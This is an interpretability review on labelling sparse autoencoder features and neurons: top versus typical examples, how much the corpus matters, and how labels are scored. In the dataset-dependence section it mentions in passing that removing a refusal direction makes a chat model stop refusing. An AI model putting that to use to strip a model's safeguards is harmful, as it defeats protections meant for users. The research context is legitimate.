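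Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature also hints that some weak firings are accidents of training. They trained a second language model that differed only in its random seed, and an autoencoder for it. One of the new autoencoder's features had activations that correlated at 0.91 with those of the original feature. It also responded to Arabic script, but its weakest firings, those below 1, were more often on Arabic than the original's were. If firing on other text were part of what such a feature represents, it should have been about as common in both models.

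Their DNA feature is a counterexample. The researchers checked it automatically with a rule that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences, but many weaker firings did not match the rule, and a reader who trusted it would have taken them for noise. When the researchers read the examples on which the feature and the rule disagreed, all but two were DNA. Some had spaces between the triplets. Another firing was on the characters "'-" in "5'-TCT", a notation that introduces a sequence, and removing the feature there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

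Templeton and colleagues also found that their four features became less specific as activations weakened, and they list several possible reasons:

- The model may use the strength of an activation to represent its confidence that a concept is present.
- The feature may fire strongly on central cases and weakly on related ideas.
- The autoencoder may fail to separate features cleanly, or features that are not quite at right angles may interfere with one another.
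- The label may be slightly wrong, and the error may be easier to see at low activations.

The weak firings are noise only under the third reason. Under the first two they are part of the feature's meaning, and under the last they are evidence against the label. Templeton and colleagues report that weak activations often still have some connection with the label. For example, the feature for transit infrastructure (trains, tunnels, bridges) fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A tunnel is also a hole that things go through, so this firing need not be an error.

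Even so, they are not much concerned about the weakest activations. In their experience, setting activations below a threshold to zero makes features more specific without substantially increasing the error in reconstructing the model's states. This supports ignoring the weakest activations, but it is much weaker support for ignoring everything outside the top twenty examples, because we can expect the error to stay small only when the discarded activations are tiny.

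Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove weak firings altogether. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which are built like sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one of the model's components from its input. In a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, one transcoder feature fired inside the documentation strings of Python code in the top seven deciles of its activation, and on a wider range of non-code text in the lower deciles. A label based on documentation strings would therefore describe most of this feature's firings well and be misleading only about the weakest ones. This problem is much milder than in the invented mixture, where the top 20 examples were misleading about nine tenths of the firings.

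Quirke and colleagues then trained transcoders whose activations could only be 0 or 1, so features could not fire weakly on unrelated text. The average feature became easier to label. But the binary transcoders also had more features that fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these had no discernible meaning. When they weighted each feature's score by how often it fired, the binary version often did worse than the ordinary one. They suspect that the information normally held in low activations had moved into the high-frequency features.

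The weak firings may carry something that the transcoder needs, which comes back elsewhere when they are gone. The results don't all agree, though. In a single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary version scored higher even after weighting by frequency (0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing, and 0.70 against 0.67 on detection). But the binary transcoders predicted the model's behaviour less accurately, which is some evidence that the exact strength of a firing carries information, whether or not a reader can describe it.

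### Do the strongest firings matter most?

Even if weak firings mean something, one could argue for giving priority to strong ones because they affect the model's output more. Bricken and colleagues recommend a plot that weights each firing by its activation. Weighted this way, most of the Arabic feature's activation comes from Arabic text, even though about a fifth of its firings are on other tokens.

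Weighting firings by activation does not justify the label in the mixture. B firings are on average three times as strong as A firings, but A firings are nineteen times as common, so A still accounts for 86% of the total activation.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this balance in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They averaged the two changes to get the neuron's impact on each image, then added up the sizes of these impacts, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

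| Strongest images | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

One popular labelling method for vision neurons uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, and another uses the top 100. Each of the top 15 has more than eight times the impact of an average image, but together they account for only about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's total impact. Strong activations matter more near the network's output, where the strongest 10% of images account for 39% of the impact, compared with 12% in the first layer.

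The content of the images can also change across the activation range. Neuron 136, in ResNet-50's last block of layers, fires most strongly on images related to snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. A label based only on its top images would miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all images. For neurons in the last block, the activations predicted from these descriptions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods. Some of the gain probably comes from the longer descriptions, because the earlier methods gave each neuron a single description.

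These figures are for neurons in a vision model, and they don't transfer directly to sparse autoencoder features. A feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so its impact is confined to a small set of contexts, and twenty examples are a larger share of that set. The measure also adds up changes regardless of sign, so small, meaningless disturbances on tens of thousands of images all count towards a neuron's impact, which may make weak activations look more important than they are. Finding out whether the result holds for autoencoders would require repeating the experiment on only the tokens where a feature fires.

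There is a related measurement on autoencoder features in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). To a first approximation, removing a feature at one token changes the model's output by a·g, where a is the activation and g is how steeply the output changes along the feature's direction. The average over many tokens splits into two parts:

`E[a·g] = E[a] · E[g] + Cov(a, g)`

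If the output were equally sensitive to a feature whether or not the feature fired, the covariance between activation and sensitivity would be zero, and average activation would be a fair guide to the feature's effect. In four language models, the covariance was larger than the part of the effect estimated from average activation in 17% to 52% of cases, where a case is one feature direction on one task. In 4% to 26% of cases, including the covariance reversed the sign of the estimated effect, so average activation alone would suggest that a feature helps when it hurts, or the reverse.

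This undermines activation as a measure of effect, but it doesn't show that weak firings matter more than strong ones. Sparse features are zero on most tokens, so much of the covariance may come from the difference between tokens where the feature is on and tokens where it is off. The steepness could also be greater at strong firings, and they would then matter even more than we would expect from their activations.

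The most thorough way to prioritize strong firings is to treat a feature as off whenever its activation is below about half its maximum. Each active feature would then have a clear meaning, such as "this text is definitely about the Golden Gate Bridge". In the mixture, the cut-off would be about 10, leaving about 18 of the 10,000 firings, nearly all of them about B. The label "B" would then be correct, but the cut-off would discard 98% of the feature's activation.

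A cut-off at half the maximum removes less from a real feature, but it still removes something. The highest activation among the listed contexts for the "example" feature on Neuronpedia is 49.69. A cut-off at half of that would remove "illustration" and "instance", which might be acceptable, but also "lead by example" and "in the example program", where the word is the same as in the top examples. Bricken and colleagues' experiments on the Arabic feature are also evidence against the rule. Removing the feature made predictions of Arabic text worse even where it was active at about half the strength of the strongest examples, although the effect was smaller than at full strength.

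The main objection to the cut-off comes from the study of circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes its output. Suppose a feature in a later layer adds up two earlier ones, for the Golden Gate Bridge and for positive sentiment, and fires when the sum is above 5. A researcher who knows only what the bridge feature means at high activations can explain why the later feature fires when the bridge feature is at 8. If the bridge feature is at 2 and the sentiment feature is at 4, the later feature also fires, but the researcher can't explain what the 2 contributed. Hiding weak activations therefore makes each feature easier to interpret but leaves gaps in the explanation of later features that depend on them.

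A model might also represent something important, such as deception, only as weak activations spread over many features, each of which looks like noise. An experiment by Templeton and colleagues gives some evidence against this for errors in code. They found a feature that fires on many kinds of bugs, and set it to minus five times its maximum while the model read a program with a misspelt variable name. The model then predicted the program's output as if the bug were not there. If many other features had also carried the information about the bug, changing this one should not have been enough. But minus five times the maximum is a much larger change than switching the feature off, and it may have overwhelmed the others.

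## Would a different corpus suggest a different label?

In the invented mixture, 5% of the feature's firings were about concept B, and that was enough to fill the top 20 with B. But the 5% depends on the corpus. If a researcher searched text in which B is rarer or more common, the same feature would produce a different ranked list, and a random sample of its firings would change too. With everything else as before, the expected numbers are:

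| B's share of firings in the corpus | Examples about B in the top 20 | Examples about B in 40 random firings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 19 | 2 |
| 60% | 20 | 24 |

The top of the list changes completely between the first row and the third, while a random sample hardly changes, so typical examples are safer as long as B stays rare. But they depend on the corpus too. The label "A" has a recall of 95% in the 5% corpus and only 40% in the 60% corpus. A label's recall is always relative to a corpus, because the text determines which firings there are.

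### Three labels for one BERT neuron

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found this problem before anyone used sparse autoencoders on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they studied a language model Google released in 2018. BERT places a special token at the start of its input, and the 768 numbers its final layer produces there can serve as a summary of the sentence. The researchers called each of the 768 positions a neuron.

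*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* ranked the sentences of several corpora by the activation of neuron 221. Among 164,246 Quora questions, the top-ranked ones were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the top-ranked ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top-ranked ones described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

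To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia. They then showed annotators ten sentences at a time from one corpus and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained either the sentences with the highest activations for a randomly chosen neuron, those with the highest activations for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. Annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for high activation or at random. Two people judged each set.

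| | Number | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns rarely agreed across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over the four corpora, but this average is less reliable than the percentages. Their counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 sets for the 25 neurons, or one per neuron, so it is unclear how many neurons the average is based on. Some annotators also listed several patterns for a single set, which would raise the average even if the corpus made no difference.

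The ten sentences that most strongly activated a random direction looked meaningful as often as a neuron's top ten did, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in particular. Similarly, autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models can get high label scores. So a clear common theme in a unit's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the unit represents that theme.

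### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. When they plotted the sentences by their 768 numbers, the four corpora formed separate clusters, and a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly lie at the edge of a cluster, and the sentences at the edge of the Quora cluster differ from those at the edge of the cluster of novels.

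This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Their explanation for that is what they call local semantic coherence. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of a cluster are often neighbours and share a subject, even if that subject doesn't become more common along the neuron's direction. They tested this by comparing the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for units in which annotators had found a pattern than for the others (0.026 against 0.010, where 1 would be complete overlap). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are very small, so I consider this modest support.

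The third cause is that annotators can see patterns that are not there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

They also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. But the illusion persisted when they left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences, so removing outliers, which helped so much with autoencoders, was not enough here.

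Some neurons did have a meaning that held in all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's values into fifths and looked for words that became steadily more or less common from the weakest fifth to the strongest. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, though chance alone would give close to zero. Looking at the top ten sentences from one corpus isn't enough to tell these few general patterns from the many local ones.

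### Does this happen to autoencoder features?

A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so even an irrelevant corpus will contain ten sentences that activate it most strongly. An autoencoder feature can stay at zero, so if the corpus lacks the feature's subject, the list of examples should be short or empty. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports labels for 540 language-specific features, and an English corpus would contain few examples for most of them. A missing label is better than a wrong one because the researcher can see that it is missing.

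Paulo and colleagues measured how often this happens. The text in their pipeline came from RedPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, but they also tried the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text that is closer to what the Gemma 2 9b autoencoders were trained on. The figures are averages over the model's layers, for autoencoders with 131,000 features and text in stretches of 256 tokens:

| | RedPajama | The Pile |
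|---|---|---|
| Features that never fired | 15% | 1% |
| Features that fired rarely (about 200 times at most) or never | 30% | 15% |

The share of features that never fired also depended on the length of the text, falling from 15% to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. In a smaller autoencoder with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues take this to suggest that the larger autoencoder learned more features specific to its training data. If they are right, the choice of corpus will matter more as autoencoders grow.

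For the features that fired often enough to label, the corpus hardly affected the scores, with a median detection score of 0.74 for RedPajama and 0.76 for the Pile. This suggests that either corpus can produce good labels, but it doesn't show that both produce the same ones. The pipeline tests each label on contexts from the same corpus as the examples used to write it, so all three labels for neuron 221 might have scored well, each on its own corpus. Testing whether labels carry over would require writing them from one corpus and scoring them on the other. RedPajama and the Pile are also both broad mixtures, much more alike than Quora questions and novels.

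van der Ben and colleagues used a wider range of text. They labelled the same features from the Pile, from C4 (cleaned web pages), from Wikipedia and from computer code on GitHub, showing the explainer up to ten top examples each time. Of the 258 features in the small model Pythia-160M that fired on at least one of the four, 190 fired on all of them. They then measured how similar a feature's labels were to one another, using a model that converts each label to a vector and takes the cosine between vectors (1 means the same direction):

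| What changed between the labels | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The examples, redrawn from the top 100 in one corpus | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The explainer model | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The corpus | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Changing the corpus altered the labels more than redrawing the examples did, and about as much as switching to another explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all these similarities as high, but that is hard to judge without knowing how similar the labels of two unrelated features would be. A cosine of 0.84 could correspond to a change from "songs" to "song titles" or to something much worse.

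The features' detection scores were also unstable across corpora. On a scale where 1 means that every feature keeps its score, changing the corpus gave 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus. Redrawing examples within a single corpus also gave low values, 0.18 and 0.07 respectively, so much of the instability may be noise from small samples of contexts, and little of it can be attributed to the corpus. The average scores barely changed (for Pythia, from 0.66 on the Pile to 0.69 on code), so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this instability.

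Results on individual concepts are mixed. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was labelled as related to hallucination, based on a dataset of model answers with and without invented content. The feature's strongest examples among 10,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, also fit the label. Activations predicted from the label had a correlation of 0.67 with the real ones on 24 examples. This is one feature, though, and probably one that looked promising. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested how well features detect answerable questions, using several datasets and autoencoders for Gemma 2, and found inconsistent performance outside the original domain. A feature that seems to track answerable questions in one dataset may be tracking something else that is correlated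 with them there.

I know of no experiment that repeats the BERT study on autoencoder features, with annotators reading each feature's top examples from several very different corpora. The evidence so far suggests that the illusion is milder for features, mainly because they can be inactive, but still occurs.

### The autoencoder has a corpus too

So far only the text has changed, but training an autoencoder on a different corpus can also change the features it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, compares two autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both have 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

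The test concerned refusal, for which earlier work had found a single direction in the model's internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this direction makes the model stop refusing. The autoencoder trained on chats had a feature close to this direction, which fires on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refuses. The closest feature in the Pile autoencoder fires on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" and seems to mean something like "referring to harm". It took more than 32 Pile features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than one chat feature did. The likely reason is that harmful text is common on the web but harmful *instructions* are rare, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features benefits little from using one for them.

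So a researcher studying refusal with the Pile autoencoder could label that feature perfectly and still not have a refusal feature. Similarly, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on medical text learned more specific and interpretable medical features than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders.

However, training is partly random, so differences between two autoencoders need to be compared with a baseline. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features, although only the random seed differed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on a fraction of the data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely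 matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. That 29% is about the same as the 30% Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the seed, though the models and matching criteria differ.

The text used to train an autoencoder also affects how repeatable its features are. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. For Pythia 2.8B, the pairs shared 29% of their features when the training text was the model's own output, and 13% when it was FLAN, a set of instructions unlike anything in the model's training. Text unlike a model's training data seems to give less stable features. For five other models, though, ordinary web text mostly gave slightly more repeatable features than the model's own output.

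The refusal study trained only one autoencoder for each combination of model and dataset, so some of its gap could be due to chance. But it also trained two more on Qwen's base model, which has had no chat training, and the one trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile autoencoder for the chat model did. Both comparisons favour chat data, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

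The choice of training data can change label scores even when the labelling method stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible, rather than chosen at random. The resulting features got higher label scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but the autoencoders reconstructed the model's states less accurately.

### Typical of which text?

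A random sample of a feature's firings on the Pile represents its behaviour only on text like the Pile. People mostly use language models for other purposes, such as answering questions, writing code or acting as agents, and the feature may fire on different text in those settings. This mismatch is common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on documents of the kind used to pre-train GPT-4o, then applied it to chat conversations with later versions of the model. Labels based on those documents would describe how the features behave on text the study was not trying to explain.

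Sampling more from the same corpus does not show whether a different corpus would suggest a different label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a bootstrap that resamples the dataset many times, labels the neuron on each version, and keeps a set of candidate labels with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. This is a good way to measure how much a label depends on which examples were sampled, but resampling a corpus of Quora questions will not add text from novels.

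Searching a varied corpus helps more, provided somebody checks where the examples come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile and reported that each neuron's strongest prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, but acknowledged that a neuron could still reach its maximum on only one kind of text. The check takes little effort, and it would have exposed the problem with neuron 221 if the Quora questions, the Wikipedia sentences and the novels had been pooled and had all reached the top of the list. But one corpus could have filled the whole list, because the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of the comparisons between two corpora.

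The more direct solution is to keep the corpora separate, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended, and to include the text on which the label will be used. For a refusal feature, that means including conversations, because the formatting tokens at the end of a user's request don't occur in ordinary web pages. Even a large random sample of the feature's firings on web pages would contain none of the cases that matter for the label.

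## Do labels written from typical examples score better?

Labels written from typical examples score slightly better on average than labels written from top examples, but for any one feature either kind can be much better. The main evidence is an experiment in which Paulo and colleagues varied only how they chose the examples for labelling, then tested every label on firings of all strengths.

### The design

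Paulo and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the contexts shown to the explainer: at random from all those on which the feature fires, in equal numbers from each activation decile, or only from those on which it fires most strongly. They tested more than 500 features from a 131,000-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 9b. The explainer was again Llama 3.1 70b, and it read 40 contexts of 32 tokens for each feature.

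They then tested each label on 200 other contexts. The feature fires on 100 of these, ten from each decile, and stays at zero on the other 100. Because each decile holds a tenth of the feature's firings, the share of the 100 firing contexts that the label fits estimates its recall in the corpus. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing each label only on the strongest contexts would have hidden the differences they found.

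### Fuzzing, detection and embedding

In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature fires in a context, which tests whether the label describes the right kind of passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the feature fires on, which tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees five contexts at a time. Both scores are accuracies, so guessing gives 0.5.

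Embedding uses a small model with 400 million parameters to convert the label and every context into vectors. It then ranks the contexts by how close their vectors are to the label's, without asking a language model any questions. The score is the probability that a firing context ranks above a non-firing one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A test that covers every decile needs many contexts per feature, so the cost of scoring matters. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with 100 contexts each costs about $50 by embedding, $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Token-by-token prediction costs at least $3,600.

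Fuzzing and detection scores agree with human judgement better than embedding scores do. Human raters graded how well 81 labels fitted 700 contexts on a four-point scale, and the rank correlation with their grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. Embedding scores seem to reflect subject matter better than grammar. One label described logical operators and conjunctions, and a scorer that used it to predict activations token by token reached a correlation of 0.73. For instance, it picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The same label scored 0.43 on embedding, worse than guessing, because a sentence containing "plus" does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

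### A small gain on two scores out of three

The table gives the median score for each way of choosing examples, with the range of the middle half of the features in brackets.

| Score | Random firings | Equal numbers from each decile | Strongest firings | No examples (a random label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
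| Embedding | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that sampling beyond the top examples significantly improves the scores. Their results support this for fuzzing and, less clearly, for detection, but labels written from top examples scored best on embedding, probably because they are more concise and specific and so make better search queries. Embedding scores agree least with human judgments, so they should probably count for less than the other two.

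The gain from typical examples is small compared with what top examples already achieve. Labels written from top examples achieved 85% of the decile-sampled labels' improvement over a random label on fuzzing, and 91% on detection. Reducing the number of typical examples from 40 to 10 lowered scores about as much as switching to top examples, from 0.76 to 0.73 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.71 on detection. Using the small Llama as explainer lowered the fuzzing score more than either change.

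The gain is also small compared with the differences between features. On fuzzing, the medians for decile-sampled and top examples are 0.04 apart, while the scores of the middle half of features span almost 0.2. If the scores are normally distributed, a decile-sampled label for one feature outscores a top-example label for another about 58% of the time on fuzzing and 54% on detection. The medians do not show how many features got a better label from typical examples and how many got a worse one.

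An accuracy measured on 200 contexts has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of that size in a single feature's score could easily be chance. The median over 500 features is much steadier. Many published tests use too few contexts to detect a difference that small in any one feature. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on ten firing and ten random contexts per feature, which gives a standard error of around 0.1 if we treat the score as an accuracy. The ten features that scored best on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as chance would predict.

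*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that scoring a label is an indirect way to measure a feature's interpretability, because choices made in writing the label can influence the score. It proposes testing the feature's activating contexts without using a label.

Random sampling and decile sampling give similar results because they choose similar examples. A random draw of 40 contains, on average, four examples from each decile (tenth) of the firings, and decile sampling makes it exactly four. The chance that a random draw misses a given decile is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. By contrast, the strongest 40 contexts all lie in the top decile whenever the feature has at least 400 firing contexts. The choice matters less for rarer features. If a feature has only 50 firing contexts, any two selections of 40 share at least 30.

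### Strong firings, weak firings and no firing

The medians combine two effects that partly cancel out. With labels from top examples, the scorer was better at recognising contexts where the feature does not fire, but it missed more of the contexts where the feature does fire, and its misses increased as the firing got weaker. With labels from typical examples, accuracy also fell towards the weakest decile, but less steeply.

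So labels from top examples tend to be too narrow, and labels from typical examples tend to be too broad. Which error is worse depends partly on how the test weighs them. Suppose that a feature fires in 1% of contexts, which is about the rate for the "example" feature in GPT-2 if the contexts are 32 tokens long. Here are two invented labels for it:

| | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Firing contexts that it fits | 70% | 62% |
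| Non-firing contexts that it fits | 4% | 2% |
| Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of both | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Precision in the corpus | 15% | 24% |

The broad label scores 0.03 higher on the test, about the size of the gap that Paulo and colleagues found on fuzzing. Yet in the corpus, the feature is considerably more likely to fire on a context that fits the narrow label than on one that fits the broad label. The test has equal numbers of firing and non-firing contexts, but in the corpus non-firing contexts outnumber firing ones by 99 to 1, so a small difference in the share of non-firing contexts that a label wrongly fits has a large effect on its precision.

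Paulo and colleagues argue that correctly identifying non-firing contexts seems relatively more important, because firing contexts are a tiny fraction of all contexts. Typical examples are the better choice for someone who wants to know everything that removing a feature would change, because that requires high recall. Precision is more useful for predicting from a label whether the feature will fire on a particular passage.

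### Buffers and leftovers

Two features show how large the difference can be for a single feature, and that it can go either way:

| Feature | Label from | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Typical examples | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Buffers | Top examples | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Leftover food | Typical examples | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Leftover food | Top examples | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For the buffer feature, whose typical examples also included "Buffy", the narrow label scored 0.74 and the wider label scored 0.93. The test used equal numbers of firing and non-firing contexts, so accuracy is the average of the share of firing contexts accepted and the share of non-firing contexts rejected. Buffers are a rare subject, so the scorer probably rejected nearly all the non-firing contexts. If so, the narrow label fitted only about half of the firing ones. The wider label's score means it fitted at least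 86% of them.

The other feature is in a late layer of the same model. From its top examples, the explainer wrote a label about food and events involving food, often with leftovers. From typical examples, it wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and "words that signal possession or quantity". This label fits almost any English sentence and scored barely above a random label.

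The food label's score of 0.89 means that it fits most of this feature's weaker firings, so they are not just noise. Even if the scorer rejected every non-firing context, it must have accepted at least 78 of the 100 firing contexts to reach that score. Only ten of those 100 came from the top decile, so at least 68 of the other 90 also fitted the label. Most of the typical examples were therefore probably about food, and the explainer failed to identify the topic.

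The two failures have different causes. The top examples of the buffer feature did not contain "Buffy", so no explainer could have put it in the label. The typical examples of the food feature probably contained the pattern, and a more capable explainer might have found it. Across the whole set of features, showing the explainer how strong each activation was, which could have helped it give less weight to the weak ones, raised the median scores by only 0.01. Asking it to reason step by step did not help either. But the explainer was Llama 3.1 70b, a 2024 model that Paulo and colleagues ran in a compressed form. If current models are better at finding a diluted pattern, repeating the experiment with one of them should widen the lead of typical examples.

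Some features fall between these extremes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones relate to international conflict more broadly. A label based on either set would be partly right. Another feature fires most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include "shuttle" in a context unrelated to space, and "enterprise" in a passage about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a Space Shuttle. These apparently stray firings are evidence that the feature responds partly to particular words and not only to spaceflight. The top examples alone would not show this.

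### Newer comparisons

A later study compares different parts of the activation range, though for neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that writes five labels for each unit. It samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. To test a label, a language model writes ten passages that contain the concept, and the score is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to one of these than to a random passage. The researchers repeated the procedure on other parts of the range for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

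| Source of the passages | Best of the five labels | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second quarter | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Labels written from the top quarter of examples scored no worse than labels written from the top 1%, so for these neurons reading only the most extreme examples had no advantage. Labels from the lowest quarter were no better than labels from random sentences. This isn't necessarily evidence against typical examples, because a neuron's lowest quarter may consist largely of text to which it barely responds, and a sparse feature is zero on such text. The "example" feature would fire on about 16% of 512-token passages, the length used in the study, so the top quarter would include every passage on which it fires, even weakly.

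A narrow label can also score very well on this test, because the test measures whether text written to fit the label activates the neuron and does not measure recall. For autoencoder features, the method's best labels scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.54 in Gemma 2, too close to chance to show much about how to choose examples. The test averages each unit's activation over the whole passage, which may suit neurons better than features that fire on only a few tokens.

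Showing the explainer more top examples is another possible remedy. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote labels for 1,000 autoencoder features from 5, 15 or 50 top examples. They then tested how much more strongly each feature activates on text written from its label than on random text, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average score was 0.56 with five examples, 0.57 with 15 and 0.60 with 50, so ten times as many examples raised it by only 0.04. If the strongest contexts are all of one kind, adding more of them mostly repeats the same evidence. The explainer may also be unable to make use of more examples, since Paulo and colleagues found no further gain beyond 40 even when the examples were typical.

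### What labelling procedures do now

Despite these results, many researchers still write labels from top examples or from a mixture made up mostly of them. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, combines the contexts that activate a feature most strongly with others sampled in proportion to their activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that the explainer in this procedure sees ten top contexts and five sampled in proportion to activation, each 21 tokens long. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same number of each.

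Other papers use only top examples. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) collects each feature's strongest contexts from 6,000 stretches of text and shows the explainer 12 of them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system for generating labels, ranks a feature's stored contexts on Neuronpedia by their highest activation and keeps up to 12. By contrast, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) samples documents across the whole range of activation and adds some on which the feature is inactive.

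The mixtures differ in the test as well as in the labelling:

| Study | Contexts for writing the label | Contexts for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 from all deciles | 100 from all deciles, 100 non-firing |
| *SAEBench* | 10 top, 5 in proportion to activation | 2 top, 2 in proportion to activation, 10 random |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 10 top, 5 in proportion to activation | 2 top, 10 in proportion to activation, 2 random |
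| Van der Ben and colleagues | 10 top | 10 top, 10 random |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 12 top | 8 more top, 8 top contexts of other features |
| Delisle and Tan | Up to 10 top, 5 from each quarter of the range | Firing contexts and random non-firing ones |
| Dugan and colleagues | 10 from all strengths and from inactive text | 50 from all strengths and from inactive text |

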